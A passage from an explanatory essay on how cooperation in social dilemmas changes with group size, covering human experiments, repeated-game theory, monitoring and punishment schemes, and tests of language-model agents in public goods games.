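| 8 | 25 | Before every round | 73% |

Without discussion, groups did even worse than the model predicts. The model was right about the general level of overuse but not about individual choices. In many experiments, no player invested the equilibrium amount, even when the group's average was close to it. The model also predicts that the number of tokens each player has should make no difference, since the selfish choice is to invest 8 either way, but players with 25 tokens overused the resource more than players with fewer. Ostrom compares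 them to farmers who cut a shared forest with chainsaws instead of handsaws.

Discussion did more than inform players of the best plan. When an experimenter announced the plan instead, overuse changed only in the next round. Players who talked could also make promises, see from the group's results whether the others had kept them, and scold the group if someone had not, though they did not know who. With 25 tokens, players broke their agreements 25 percent of the time after a single discussion and 13 percent when they could talk before every round. Groups that also voted to introduce fines reached 90 percent of the best profit after paying for the fines.

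Willis and colleagues' assistants cannot negotiate, so they are like the silent groups. Assistants that could make agreements might do better, but the experiments in the table do not show how much better a large number of them would do, because every group had eight players, few enough to meet in one room and talk. Ostrom counts the effect of group size among the major theoretical puzzles that remain.

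She does cite field evidence from larger systems. A study of 150 irrigation systems in Nepal found that those governed by farmers were in better condition, delivered more water and produced more crops than those run by the government. The form of governance explained more of the differences than any other variable, including the number of farmers. But nobody randomly assigned the systems to farmers or officials, so farmers may have taken charge where cooperation was already easier.

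## Reciprocity in pairs and in larger groups

Agents that cannot talk to each other can still respond to what the others did in earlier rounds. The best-known rule for a pair is tit-for-tat, in which a player cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. If one of two assistants floods the web service for a minute, the other floods it in the next minute and stops once the first has stopped.

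With three assistants, A, B and C, B's retaliation against A also harms C, which may treat it as a new offence and respond in turn. According to *Friendly-rivalry solution to the iterated n-person public-goods game* (Murase and Baek, 2020), a good rule for pairs can fail in this way with three players because the third player cannot tell whether one of the others is correcting a mistake or attacking.

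### How much patience the threat requires

The "folk theorem" is a family of results in game theory about what threats of retaliation can achieve. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (Nowak, 2026) gives the version for two players. If the game goes on long enough, an equilibrium can give the players any payoffs the game allows, as long as both get more than they would from mutual defection.

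Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved a version of the folk theorem for any number of players. Each player must get more than the lowest payoff the others could jointly force on it, see what the others did, and give enough weight to later rounds. For three or more players, they added the condition that payoffs must not all rise and fall together. If they did, the group could not reward players for carrying out a punishment that lowers their own payoffs without also rewarding the player they punished.

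The public goods game does not need this last condition. If everyone stops contributing, no player can gain by starting again alone, so nobody needs a reward for carrying out the punishment. But for the same reason, universal defection is also an equilibrium from the first round onward, and the folk theorem does not determine which equilibrium the players will reach.

The payoffs determine how patient the players have to be. Suppose everyone contributes one unit per round until somebody fails to, after which nobody ever contributes again. This rule is known as grim trigger. While it holds, each player is better off by nm − 1 per round than if nobody contributed. A player who defects keeps its own unit and still receives m from each of the other n − 1 players, so it is better off by (n − 1)m in that round and by nothing afterwards. With a discount factor of δ, contributing is at least as good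 as defecting if

(nm − 1)/(1 − δ) ≥ (n − 1)m, which gives δ ≥ (1 − m)/((n − 1)m)

The right-hand side is the critical discount factor, the lowest one at which this threat makes cooperation worthwhile. The table gives its value for the two versions of the public goods game and for the one-season fishery, assuming the fish recover fully between seasons.

| n | Public goods, m = 0.4 | Public goods, r = 1.6 | Fishery |
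|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | no dilemma | 0.25 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| 10 | 0.17 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.96 |

With m fixed, the threat gets stronger as the group grows, because a defector always saves the same 0.6 but gives up its share of a larger total. If the multiplier is fixed instead, the threat weakens as the group grows, but the critical discount factor never rises above 1/r, or 0.625. Players with a discount factor of 0.63 could therefore sustain cooperation in a group of any size.

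The fishery has no such ceiling. Ten users who share the best total catch of 60 tons take 6 tons and earn $36 each. A user that defects does best by catching 33 tons, which earns it $109 that season. After that, everyone fishes selfishly and earns about $12 a season. As the number of users grows, each one's share of the cooperative profit shrinks toward zero but the profit from a single season of defection does not, so the critical value approaches 1. A more productive fishery would not lower the critical value, because doubling the profits doubles both the gain from defecting and the loss that follows.

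In *Cooperation in multiplayer dilemmas*, Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025) also cite standard models of competing firms in which larger groups need less patience. They conclude that theory suggests no general relationship between group size and the critical discount factor.

### Mistakes

Grim trigger is harsh on agents that make mistakes, because a single mistaken defection ends cooperation permanently. An assistant might flood a service because a bug makes it resend every request. If each agent defects by mistake in 2 percent of rounds, the chance of a round without a mistake is 96 percent for two agents, 82 percent for ten, and 36 percent for fifty. On average, the first mistake comes after about 25 rounds in a pair, 5.5 rounds in a group of ten, and 1.6 rounds in a group of fifty.

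Even in a pair, rules differ greatly in how they cope with mistakes. In *Evolution of direct reciprocity in group-structured populations*, Murase, Hilbe and Baek (2022) calculated how often two players cooperate in the long run if both use the same rule, the rule depends only on the previous round, and mistakes are very rare. Players who cooperate only if both cooperated in the previous round, which is the one-round form of grim trigger, end up almost never cooperating. Tit-for-tat players cooperate half the time, because a single mistake leads them to take turns retaliating.

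Players who use win-stay, lose-shift cooperate if both made the same choice in the previous round and defect otherwise. When both players use this rule, they cooperate nearly always. After one player's mistake, both defect once and then return to cooperation. The rule is an equilibrium only if the benefit of cooperation is at least twice its cost.

The natural extension of tit-for-tat to a larger group is to cooperate if enough of the others did so in the previous round. In the strictest version, a player cooperates only if all the others did. If three players following this rule have been cooperating and A defects once by mistake, B and C defect in the next round, and all three defect from then on unless another mistake intervenes.

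| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | defects by mistake | cooperates | cooperates |
| 2 | cooperates | defects | defects |
| 3 | defects | defects | defects |

In the second round, B and C both punish A. In the third, each of them also responds to the other's punishment, and from then on all three defect. In a pair using tit-for-tat, each player would still cooperate half the time.

A more tolerant rule prevents this. If ten agents ignore up to one defection per round, they avoid retaliation in 98 percent of rounds, compared with 82 percent if they ignore none. Fifty agents have to ignore up to three per round to do as well.

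But an agent that knows the group ignores one defection can defect in every round. The others may still have reason to continue, since one more defection would end cooperation, but their reason is weaker. Their critical discount factor follows from the same formula, with n − 1 replaced by the number of other agents who still cooperate. For ten players with a multiplier of 1.6, the critical discount factor rises from 0.58 with no free-riders to 0.66 with one, 0.75 with two and 0.88 with three. With four, the remaining six get back less than they put in. A single free-rider also uses up the group's tolerance, so the next accidental defection by another agent sets off retaliation again.

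### Which rules spread in a population

An equilibrium is of little use if no group ever reaches it. Evolutionary models start with a population of players who use various rules, and let the more successful rules become more common. In biology this happens through reproduction, but the same models can describe people or programs that copy successful players.

Boyd and Richerson (1988), in *The evolution of reciprocity in sizable groups*, studied a repeated n-person prisoner's dilemma in randomly formed groups. In their model, reciprocators keep cooperating only if enough of the others cooperated in the previous round. Boyd and Richerson found that the conditions under which reciprocity can evolve become extremely restrictive as groups grow.

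Part of the difficulty is that reciprocators are less likely to be grouped only with each other as groups get larger. If one player in ten is a reciprocator, a reciprocator in a pair has a 10 percent chance of meeting another. In a group of ten, the chance that all nine others are reciprocators is one in a billion, so players with the strictest rule would almost never cooperate beyond the first round. Players with a tolerant rule need fewer other reciprocators, but they also support the defectors in their groups.

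Hilbe, Wu and colleagues (2014), in *Cooperation and control in multiplayer social dilemmas*, found that a single player can tie its own long-run payoff to the average payoff of the others, however many there are and whatever they do. In a public goods game, for example, a player can cooperate with a probability equal to the share of the others who cooperated in the previous round. Its long-run payoff then matches their average. A generous player is more lenient, so it loses more than the others when cooperation breaks down.

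The larger the group, the less generous players can be without letting a defector gain. Suppose each generous player behaves so that the others lose, on average, a fraction s of what it loses itself. In a group with two generous players and one defector, if each generous player loses L, the other two lose sL on average. One of those two is the other generous player, who also loses L, so the defector loses only 2sL − L. If s is below one half, this is negative and the defector gains. In a group of n players, s must be at least (n − 2)/(n − 1) to rule out such a gain. That minimum is 0 in a pair, 0.5 in a group of three and 0.89 in a group of ten. A generous player in a pair can therefore absorb nearly all of the loss itself and still deter defection, whereas players in a group of ten must be nearly as strict as players who match the others exactly.

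Stewart and Plotkin (2014), in *Small games and long memories promote cooperation*, studied how common stable cooperative rules are among all rules based on how often the player and the others cooperated in the last few rounds. They call a cooperative rule robust if, once everyone uses it, selection never favours a rule that does not sustain cooperation. As the number of players in a game grows, a smaller share of cooperative rules and a larger share of defecting rules are robust. Some robust cooperative rules always exist if the population is much larger than the number of players in a game. If the whole population plays in a single game, the only robust cooperative rules resemble tit-for-tat, and mistakes destabilise them.

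Stewart and Plotkin keep the multiplier fixed, so m is lower in larger games, and this explains part of the decline. But they also find that one player's punishment has less effect in a larger game.

Longer memories helped cooperation in pairs because they let players punish rare defections more effectively. In simulations with a population of ten and a multiplier of 1.2, players started with a memory of one round. When they played in pairs, longer memories evolved, cooperators displaced the defectors who had dominated at first, and average payoffs rose five- to tenfold. When all ten played together, memory had reached only two rounds after 50,000 generations, and defectors still dominated. This comparison is extreme because every defecting rule is robust when the game includes the entire population. It does not show what would happen if groups of ten formed within a population of a thousand.

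A larger population can have the opposite effect to a larger game. Nowak simulated populations in which players met only in pairs. With 100 players, many prisoner's dilemmas ended in low payoffs. With 1,000 players and a higher rate of random experimentation, players who remembered two rounds reached the highest possible payoff in almost every game he tried. So results from a thousand agents that interact in pairs are not evidence about a thousand agents that all share one resource.

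### A rule for any number of players

Murase and Baek set out to construct a rule, which they call a friendly rival, that would sustain cooperation among any number of players despite rare mistakes. It is friendly because a group in which everyone uses it nearly always cooperates, and a rival because no other player can do better than its user in the long run. Together these properties make it an equilibrium. A player who switches to another rule cannot end up ahead of the rest, and the group's total cannot exceed what full cooperation yields, so the player gains nothing by switching.

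The rule has five parts:

- If everyone cooperated in the last round, cooperate.
- If you have defected at least as often as each of the others since cooperation broke down, accept punishment by cooperating.
- If somebody has defected more often than you, defect.
- If the last round of full cooperation is too long ago to remember, but all players except one cooperated in the last round, cooperate.
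- In all other cases, defect.

Players in a group of n have to remember the last 2n − 1 rounds, which is three rounds for a pair and 19 for a group of ten. The first three parts also require that the players' numbers of defections in those rounds differ by less than n.

In the three-player example, A defects by mistake in the first round. In the second, A cooperates while B and C defect, as with the strict form of tit-for-tat. Each player has then defected once, so all three cooperate in the third round. B keeps count of how often each player has defected, so it does not respond to C's punishment of A. Three players can recover from any two mistakes in this way, and n players from any n − 1.

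Murase and Baek simulated groups in which everyone used the rule and made one mistake per 10,000 moves. The probability of full cooperation was 0.999 with two players, 0.997 with three and 0.978 with four. They write that "the n-person social dilemma is solved" in this sense.

That claim depends on an unlimited number of rounds. If too many mistakes come close together, the players defect until all but one of them cooperate by mistake in the same round. At one mistake in 10,000 moves, this would take four players about 250 billion rounds. Their average is high because cooperation breaks down even more rarely, so it is a poor guide to how a group that starts out defecting would do. Murase and Baek note that at any given error rate, there may be a limit to how many players the rule can support.

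The rule also requires players to know what each of the others did, so Willis and colleagues' agents, which learn only the number of cooperators, could not use it. In simulations against players with randomly chosen one-round rules, a player using the rule behaved much like one that always defects.

Murase and Baek found that the rule spread well in simulated populations that played in groups of three. They have not proved that it withstands every competitor in groups of three or more, but none of the five million random competitors they tested had a better chance of taking over than a competitor with no advantage would have.

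Evolution would rarely produce friendly-rival rules by chance. Murase and Baek (2023), in *Grouping promotes both partnership and rivalry with long memory in direct reciprocity*, calculated that only about four in ten million rules with a three-round memory are friendly rivals in a pair. These rules still became dominant when the population was divided into groups whose members occasionally copied outsiders. A player had to be strict to survive within its group, but cooperative groups did better than others. All the games, even those within larger groups, were between two players.

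### Experiments with people

In most experiments on group size, adding players also changes the critical discount factor. Martínez-Martínez and Normann designed a prisoner's dilemma for two, three, four, six and nine players that keeps that factor constant. In the basic version, each player gets 14 points if all cooperate and 10 if all defect. A lone defector gets 18 and a lone cooperator gets 6, regardless of group size. Grim trigger is therefore an equilibrium at any discount factor above 0.5.

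Players could switch between cooperating and defecting at any moment, and each game ended at a random time, after 60 seconds on average. They saw what proportion of their group was cooperating but not who had defected. Everyone played 21 games in groups of different sizes, with new partners each time.

Players cooperated 57 percent of the time in pairs but only 13 percent of the time in groups of nine. Pairs and groups of three also learned to cooperate, and their cooperation rates rose by 29 and 45 percentage points between the first seven games and the last seven. Cooperation did not increase in groups of four or more, whose members rarely all cooperated at once. The same people played in groups of all sizes, so the difference cannot be due to larger groups having more selfish members. However, only three sessions used this version of the game, each with at most 24 people who kept meeting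 one another, so there are few independent observations.

Martínez-Martínez and Normann attribute the decline to uncertainty about what the others will do. In the basic version, a player who starts by cooperating gives up 4 points, whatever the others do. It gains 4 points in every later step only if all the others also start by cooperating and continue as long as everybody else does. If each of them does so with probability p, the chance that all of them do is p^(n−1). The table shows how large p has to be for cooperation to be worth trying. The first column of probabilities uses the tenth-of-a-second steps in which the computer recorded the game, and the other gives players a full second to react.

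| Players | p needed, reaction in 0.1 seconds | p needed, reaction in 1 second |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2% | 2% |
| 3 | 4% | 13% |
| 4 | 12% | 26% |
| 6 | 28% | 44% |
| 9 | 45% | 60% |

A player in a pair should try cooperating even if the other is very unlikely to reciprocate, while a player in a group of nine needs considerable confidence that every one of the others will. This fits the direction of the results, but it does not explain why pairs cooperated only 57 percent of the time.

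In another version, a lone defector got 22 points, which raised the critical discount factor to two-thirds. People cooperated less at every group size, and group size no longer had a statistically significant effect. Martínez-Martínez and Normann had expected a smaller effect because cooperation was already difficult in pairs.

They also tested whether letting people build up cooperation gradually would help. In three further sessions, players used a slider to choose any level between full defection and full cooperation. These players cooperated much less than those who had only two options, because too few were willing to raise their level first and wait for others to follow.

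*Testing Models of Strategic Uncertainty* (Boczoń et al., 2025) describes similar experiments with two, four and ten players. In the game, a player benefits from the others' cooperation only if all of them cooperate. Martínez-Martínez and Normann report that Boczoń and colleagues also found that uncertainty about what others would do reduced cooperation in larger groups, and that players who could communicate overcame much of it.

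An older experiment on competing sellers found a similar drop in cooperation from small to slightly larger groups. In *Two are few and four are many*, Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2004) had two to five sellers repeatedly choose how much to produce, with a price that fell as total output rose. This game has the same structure as the one-season fishery, with output in place of catch. Pairs sometimes restrained their output. Groups of three tended to produce the selfish equilibrium amount, and groups of four or five never showed restraint. In this kind of game, the critical discount factor rises from 0.53 with two players to 0.64 with five, so we cannot tell from these results alone whether larger groups showed less restraint because of weaker incentives or greater uncertainty.

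Larger groups might also cooperate less if people were less willing to reciprocate in them. Li and Noussair (2023), in *Conditional cooperation and group size*, tested this with 66 students who each played a public goods game in groups of 2, 4 and 8, with m at 0.7. The students had 20 points and decided how much to contribute for every possible average contribution by the others. They learned no results until the end. Between 45 and 48 percent were conditional cooperators, who gave more when the others gave more, and this share hardly changed with group size. Two-thirds of the students showed the same type of behaviour in all three group sizes.

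When the students chose a contribution without knowing what the others would give, they gave an average of 4.9 points in pairs, 6.8 in groups of four and 7.2 in groups of eight. Li and Noussair infer that conditional cooperators correctly expected the others to give more in larger groups. Martínez-Martínez and Normann found the reverse, but the stakes were different, because in this experiment m was fixed and the multiplier rose from 1.4 in pairs to 5.6 in groups of eight.

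Students who were conditional cooperators at every group size raised their contributions by about 0.78 points for each point that the others' average rose. If people responded this way to the previous round of a repeated game, a player in a pair who cut its contribution from 20 points to 0 would cause its partner to give about 15 points less. In a group of eight, the average that each of the others sees would fall by only 2.9 points, and each would give about 2.3 points less, for a total of 16 points across the seven. The defector would save 6 points at either group size and lose about 11 in the next round. If the multiplier stayed at 1.4 instead, the defector in the group of eight would save 16.5 points and lose only 2.8.

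## Identifying and punishing defectors in a large group

Murase and Baek's friendly rivals have to count how often each player has defected, but agents that share a resource may see only how much of it is left. If there are only two agents, each can still work out what the other took. Suppose two users of the one-season fishery agree to take 30 tons each, but the stock shrinks by 75 tons instead of 60. A user who took 30 knows that the other took 45. If three users had agreed to take 20 tons each and the stock shrank by the same 75 tons, an honest user would know only that the other two took 55 tons between them instead of 40. One might have taken 35 and the other 20, or each might have taken 27.5.

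Tarui, Mason and colleagues (2006), in *Cooperation in the Commons with Unobservable Actions*, analysed a fishery with three or more users who see the stock but not each other's catches. Nobody can tell who overfished, so everyone is punished. After a season in which the total catch was too high, all users overfish for one season, so heavily that they lose money, and then let the stock recover and go back to cooperating. If anyone fishes less than the punishment requires, it starts again.

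As in the one-season fishery, cheating is more tempting in a larger group. But each user also has to overfish less to carry out the punishment, which makes the threat more credible. In a numerical example with a discount factor of 0.9, the punishment meets the condition for credibility with four users but not with three. From four users upward, the growing temptation matters more, and cooperation gets harder. (Three users might still manage with a milder punishment.)

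Tarui and colleagues compare this with an experiment by Mason and Phillips on groups of two to five, in which groups of three cooperated most. But their model starts at three users, so it cannot explain why groups of three cooperated more than pairs.

### How much a group can learn about each agent

In this model, a bad total always means that somebody cheated, but real totals also vary by accident. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026), in *Repeated Games with Many Players*, studied groups in which chance affects each agent's behaviour independently and the group sees a signal that depends only on what the agents actually did.

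Suppose the signal is an alarm that sounds whenever any agent defects. If agents never make mistakes, this alarm can sustain cooperation in a group of any size. But suppose each agent does the opposite of what it intends in 2 percent of rounds. In a group of two, the alarm sounds 4 percent of the time when both agents intend to cooperate and 98 percent of the time when one intends to defect. With 100 agents, those figures are 87 percent and 99.7 percent. With 500 agents, the alarm sounds in practically every round whether or not anyone intends to defect, so it does almost nothing to deter defection.

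If the whole group is punished when defections reach a threshold, raising the threshold reduces false alarms but also weakens deterrence. In a group of 10,000, about 200 agents defect by accident in each round, give or take 14. If punishment starts above 200 defections, accidents alone trigger it about half the time, and one deliberate defector raises that chance by less than 3 percentage points. If punishment starts only at 242 defections, false alarms fall to about 0.2 percent of rounds, but a deliberate defector raises the chance of punishment by less than 0.05 points. For this reason, Sugaya and Wolitzky find that threats to withdraw cooperation from the whole group work only if patience, measured as 1/(1 − δ), grows almost exponentially with the number of agents.

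Better signals let the group single out defectors. Signals of all kinds can be compared by their channel capacity, C, which is the most they can reduce uncertainty about the agents' individual behaviour, on average. A signal with two possible values carries at most one bit. The table shows how much information three kinds of signal can provide per agent in each round.

| Agents | One alarm for the group | Number of defectors | Separate record of each agent |
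|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 bits | 0.79 bits | 1 bit |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 1 |

Fish stocks, market prices and the count of cooperators that Willis and colleagues give their agents resemble the first two signals, since each combines everyone's behaviour into one number. Online ratings resemble the last signal.

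Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that in any equilibrium, the average amount an agent could gain in a round by switching to its selfish choice is at most

k × u × √( δ/(1 − δ) × C/n )

Here u is the range of possible payoffs in a round, and k depends on how often agents make mistakes. If the capacity per agent, C/n, is far below the discount rate, 1 − δ, this bound is close to zero. Agents then have almost nothing to gain by being more selfish, so in a social dilemma nearly all of them already defect.

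The bound shows how the need for information grows with group size, but it doesn't reliably predict the size at which cooperation in a particular group will fail. With a discount factor of 0.99, mistakes in 2 percent of rounds and a single alarm, k is so large that the formula doesn't rule out cooperation until the group has about 300,000 members, though cooperation may well fail in much smaller groups.

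The result also concerns an average, so a few closely watched agents can be exceptions. If one seller serves thousands of buyers and only the seller is tempted to cheat, a signal about the seller alone is enough.

Sugaya and Wolitzky show a near converse. If the group audits randomly chosen agents each round and makes their behaviour public, cooperation is possible when (1 − δ) × n × log n is small compared with C. This differs from the condition for failure only by the factor log n, so no other kind of monitoring could do much better than random audits as groups grow.

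As a rough example that ignores mistakes, suppose a defector saves 0.6 units, and an audited defector loses all future benefits of cooperation, worth 1 unit per round. With a discount factor of 0.99, those benefits are worth 99 units in total, so an audit probability of about 0.6 percent is enough to deter defection. One audit per round can deter about 165 agents, and a group of 1,000 needs a little over six. The number of audits grows in proportion to the group, while each agent's chance of being audited stays the same.

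Sugaya and Wolitzky give the Federation of Quebec Maple Syrup Producers as an example of a large organisation that works roughly like this. It has more than 7,000 members and monitors their sales. Members who break its rules can be fined, have their syrup impounded and eventually lose their farms. However, the federation has government backing, which groups of agents may lack.

### A few agents that always defect

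Some agents may defect regardless of the consequences, perhaps because of a bug or because their users told them to. In *Cooperation in Large Societies*, Wolitzky (2022) studies a population whose members meet in random pairs without knowing whom they are meeting. If each agent has even a small, independent chance of being a permanent defector, average payoffs in a large enough population are close to those of universal defection, however patient the other agents are.

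Suppose each agent has a 1 percent chance of being a permanent defector. A group of ten has no permanent defectors about 90 percent of the time, so a single defector stands out. A population of 10,000 has about 100, and 101 is almost as likely as 100. If an ordinary agent decides to defect in every round, the population therefore looks as if it happened to have one more permanent defector. Ordinary agents do better by joining the permanent defectors if the population tolerates them, but if it does not, it can never cooperate for long, because some are almost always present.

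*Bad Apples in Symmetric Repeated Games* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2022) extends this to games in which agents can recognise one another. Cooperation can survive only if the group can push a defector's payoff below the population's average. The group can do this in a prisoner's dilemma where agents know who their partners are, because they can defect against known defectors and cooperate with everyone else. If agents are patient and see everything that happens, this punishment is enough to sustain cooperation among the others.

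In a public goods game, members cannot withhold the good from only the defectors. Sugaya and Wolitzky show that rewarding contributors with voluntary payments also fails in a large population. An agent that neither contributes nor pays rewards does better than average, because the others do both. Fines can work if defectors cannot refuse them.

### What each remedy costs as the group grows

Agents that meet as strangers can punish a defector without knowing who it is. Kandori's *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992) analyses a scheme in which every agent cooperates until it meets a defector and defects from then on. Its later partners do the same, so defection spreads through the population and eventually reaches the original defector.

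Agents need surprisingly little patience for this scheme to work in a large population. The number of agents that have switched to defecting roughly doubles each round at first, and it takes about ten doublings to reach 1,000 agents and twenty to reach a million. According to Wolitzky, the scheme works if (1 − δ) × log n is small.

But a single mistake also sets off the spread of defection. Ellison (1994), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching*, reduced the damage by having the population occasionally return to cooperation. His version tolerates rare mistakes in a population of fixed size. But if 2 percent of agents in a population of 1,000 make a mistake each round, about 20 new outbreaks of defection start each round. Cooperation also breaks down in this version if some agents always defect.

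A reputation system directs punishment at the defector. A central system needs one record per agent, so the number of records grows in proportion to n, but an agent about to deal with a stranger has to look up only one. Without a central system, agents can pass on what they know about everyone else whenever they meet, which in a population of 1,000 means reports on 998 others in each conversation. Wolitzky reports that such gossip can restore cooperation among named agents even when some agents always defect. If each agent instead learns only what its own partner did, it needs about n rounds to check on everyone, and by then punishment may be too late to matter.

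Ratings also have to be honest, and agents have to keep the same names. On eBay in 2006 and 2007, sellers often answered a bad rating by giving the buyer one, so a cheated buyer had reason to keep quiet. In 2008 the company stopped letting sellers rate buyers negatively, and from then on only buyers' ratings of sellers mattered. If agents can easily register under new names, a punishment can never leave a defector worse off than a newcomer. One remedy is to give newcomers worse terms until they have built up a record, but this puts honest newcomers at a disadvantage too.

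Members can also punish a defector themselves, at their own expense. This creates a second dilemma, because every member would rather have someone else do it. If the multiplier is fixed, this dilemma gets worse as the group grows. Suppose each member can contribute 20 tokens, the multiplier is 1.6, and a punisher pays 1 token to take 3 from a defector. The next table shows how long one punisher would take to recover what it spent if the defector contributed everything from then on.

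| Group size | Tokens saved by defecting | Cost of a sufficient punishment | Punisher's gain per later round | Rounds to recover the cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 12 | 4 | 8 | 1 |
| 7 | 15.4 | 6 | 4.6 | 2 |
| 100 | 19.7 | 7 | 0.32 | 22 |

Punishing a defector takes little more from the punisher in a group of 100 than in a group of seven, but the punisher receives a smaller share of the benefit. If one member defects, the other 99 could split the burden and each lose little, but they would have to agree on who contributes, as in the volunteer's dilemma. If a constant proportion of members defect, the number of punishments also grows with the group.

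People often punish free-riders even when they gain nothing by it. *Punishing free-riders* (Carpenter, 2007) tested whether this willingness declines in larger groups and found no appreciable decline. Large groups contributed at rates no lower than small ones, but contributions fell when it was harder for members to monitor one another. In the threshold-game study, larger groups did worse when free-riders might escape the fine. Together, these results suggest that difficulty detecting free-riders limits large groups more than reluctance to punish them. Both experiments were with people, and neither tested groups of thousands.

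Excluding a cheat punishes only the cheat, while ending cooperation punishes everyone. In the one-season fishery with ten users, the nine who remain after an exclusion can earn $40 each instead of $36. The threat of permanent exclusion also lowers the critical discount factor from 0.75 to 0.67. With 100 users, the critical discount factor stays at about 0.96 because a user loses almost as much when cooperation breaks down as when it is excluded, but exclusion still avoids harming the other users.

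That extra income makes the threat believable, but also gives users a reason to accuse someone innocent. In a public goods game with m fixed at 0.4, by contrast, each remaining member loses 0.4 for every unit a wrongly excluded contributor would have given. Exclusion also requires a way to keep an agent out, such as cancelling its access to a web service. Some reinforcement learners have kept others out by guarding territory.

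If agents interact in pairs, they can avoid defectors by choosing their partners. Suppose each agent remembers how each partner treated it and values a payoff in the next round at 0.99 of the same payoff now. When partners are assigned at random, a payoff from the next meeting with the same partner is worth, on average, 0.92 of the same payoff now in a population of ten, 0.5 in a population of 100 and 0.09 in a population of 1,000. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, the threat of permanent defection deters defection only if this weight is at least 0.5. If agents can keep the same partner, they meet every round, so the weight is 0.99 whatever the population size. But agents that draw on the same stock affect one another whether or not they choose to be partners.

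### Tests with language-model agents

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang et al., 2025) tested whether language models will pay to enforce cooperation. Seven copies of a model played a public goods game for 15 rounds. In each round, every agent first chose between a group that allowed sanctions and one that did not. It then decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute to that group's pot, which was multiplied by 1.6.

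Agents in the sanctioning group received another 20 tokens each round, which they could keep or spend on one another. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient 1 token, and each token spent on punishment took away 3. The agents saw what everyone had done but could not talk. Because their labels changed every round, they could punish a defector immediately but could not follow its record.

The human figures in the table come from an earlier, similarly designed experiment by Gürerk and colleagues. Free-riders are agents that contributed 5 tokens or fewer.

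| Players | Average contribution (of 20) | Chose sanctioning group | Free-riders | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% (final rounds) | – | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 70% | 30% | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, medium | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 0.71 |
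| o3-mini, low | 9.3 | 43% | 7% | 0.22 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 51% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 69% | 0.60 |

The five settings at the bottom use reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They contributed less than the other models, and the o1 models often gave little or nothing. But o3-mini contributed more at higher reasoning settings, so more reasoning did not always mean less cooperation. The results for o1-preview and for o3-mini at its high setting come from single runs, and the others from five runs each.

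All the models used rewards more than punishments, whereas people did the reverse. It is hard to tell how much the sanctions increased cooperation, because the models that contributed a lot also tended to join the sanctioning group and may have been inclined to contribute anyway. Results from seven agents also can't show whether rewards would be enough in a large population. In Sugaya and Wolitzky's theory, rewards fail in large populations if some agents never contribute.

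The main comparisons all used seven agents, so they do not measure an effect of group size. The number of agents sharing a pot varied, but only because agents chose their groups. An agent alone in a group got back 1.6 tokens for each token it contributed, so it faced no dilemma. In a group of seven, an agent got back 0.23 tokens for each token it contributed.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several remedies using newer models. It tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, in every combination. Each model was told to maximise its own points. Three of the four games had two players, and the fourth was a three-player public goods game with m at 0.5.

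They tested these remedies:

- Repetition: the same agents played again with a probability of 0.8 after each round and saw the last three rounds.
- Reputation: agents changed partners every round and saw their new partners' recent behaviour. In a fuller version, they also saw how those partners' earlier partners had behaved.
- Mediation: agents could let a mediator choose for them, under a published plan that depended on how many agents had done so.
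- Contracts: agents could agree on payments to one another that depended on what each of them did.

The agents themselves proposed the mediators and contracts and voted on them. In the next table, 0 percent is the payoff when everyone defects, and 100 percent is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column gives the result after a simulation in which models that earned more became more common.

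| Remedy | Average over all combinations | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Reputation, partners' behaviour only | 32% | not calculated |
| Reputation, fuller history | 23% | not calculated |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

Without a remedy, the newer models nearly always defected, whether or not they used reasoning. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found a different pattern, but they used older models and did not tell their agents to maximise their own payoffs. That instruction could account for part of the difference.

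Reputation did worse than repetition, even though Tewolde and colleagues prove that both can sustain full cooperation if agents are patient enough. The agents punished defectors, defecting 80 to 100 percent of the time against partners that had defected in the previous round. But they cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no history, so a good record brought no reward.

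The two most successful remedies, mediation and contracts, avoid much of the monitoring problem. The mediator is told which agents have delegated and chooses their moves, and the experiment enforced the contracts exactly. In a large group, someone would have to verify each agent's behaviour before making the payments. Agreeing on a contract would also take more work. If every agent proposes a contract and votes on every proposal, three agents cast nine votes and 100 agents cast 10,000.

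Tewolde and colleagues did not vary the number of players within a game. Their three-player game has different payoffs from the two-player games, so comparing them would not isolate the effect of a third player. They note that the public goods game was harder because each agent had to deal with more than one other agent. In the first round of that game under the reputation remedy, when no agent yet had a record it could be punished for, all the models except the two versions of Gemini free-rode at least half the time.

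## Fights, alliances and bargains among three or more

Some resources go entirely to whoever wins them, so agents fight over them instead of harvesting them side by side. For example, ten assistants might want the only free slot on a computing cluster, and each could improve its chance by sending more requests, at a cost to its user. The standard model of such a fight is a contest that economist Gordon Tullock introduced in 1980. Each of n contenders spends its effort whether it wins or loses, and its chance of winning is its share of everyone's total effort. An assistant that sends 30 of the 100 requests has a 30 percent chance of getting the slot.

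### The cost of fighting

If the prize is worth V, a contender that spends x while the others together spend X can expect

V × x/(x + X) − x

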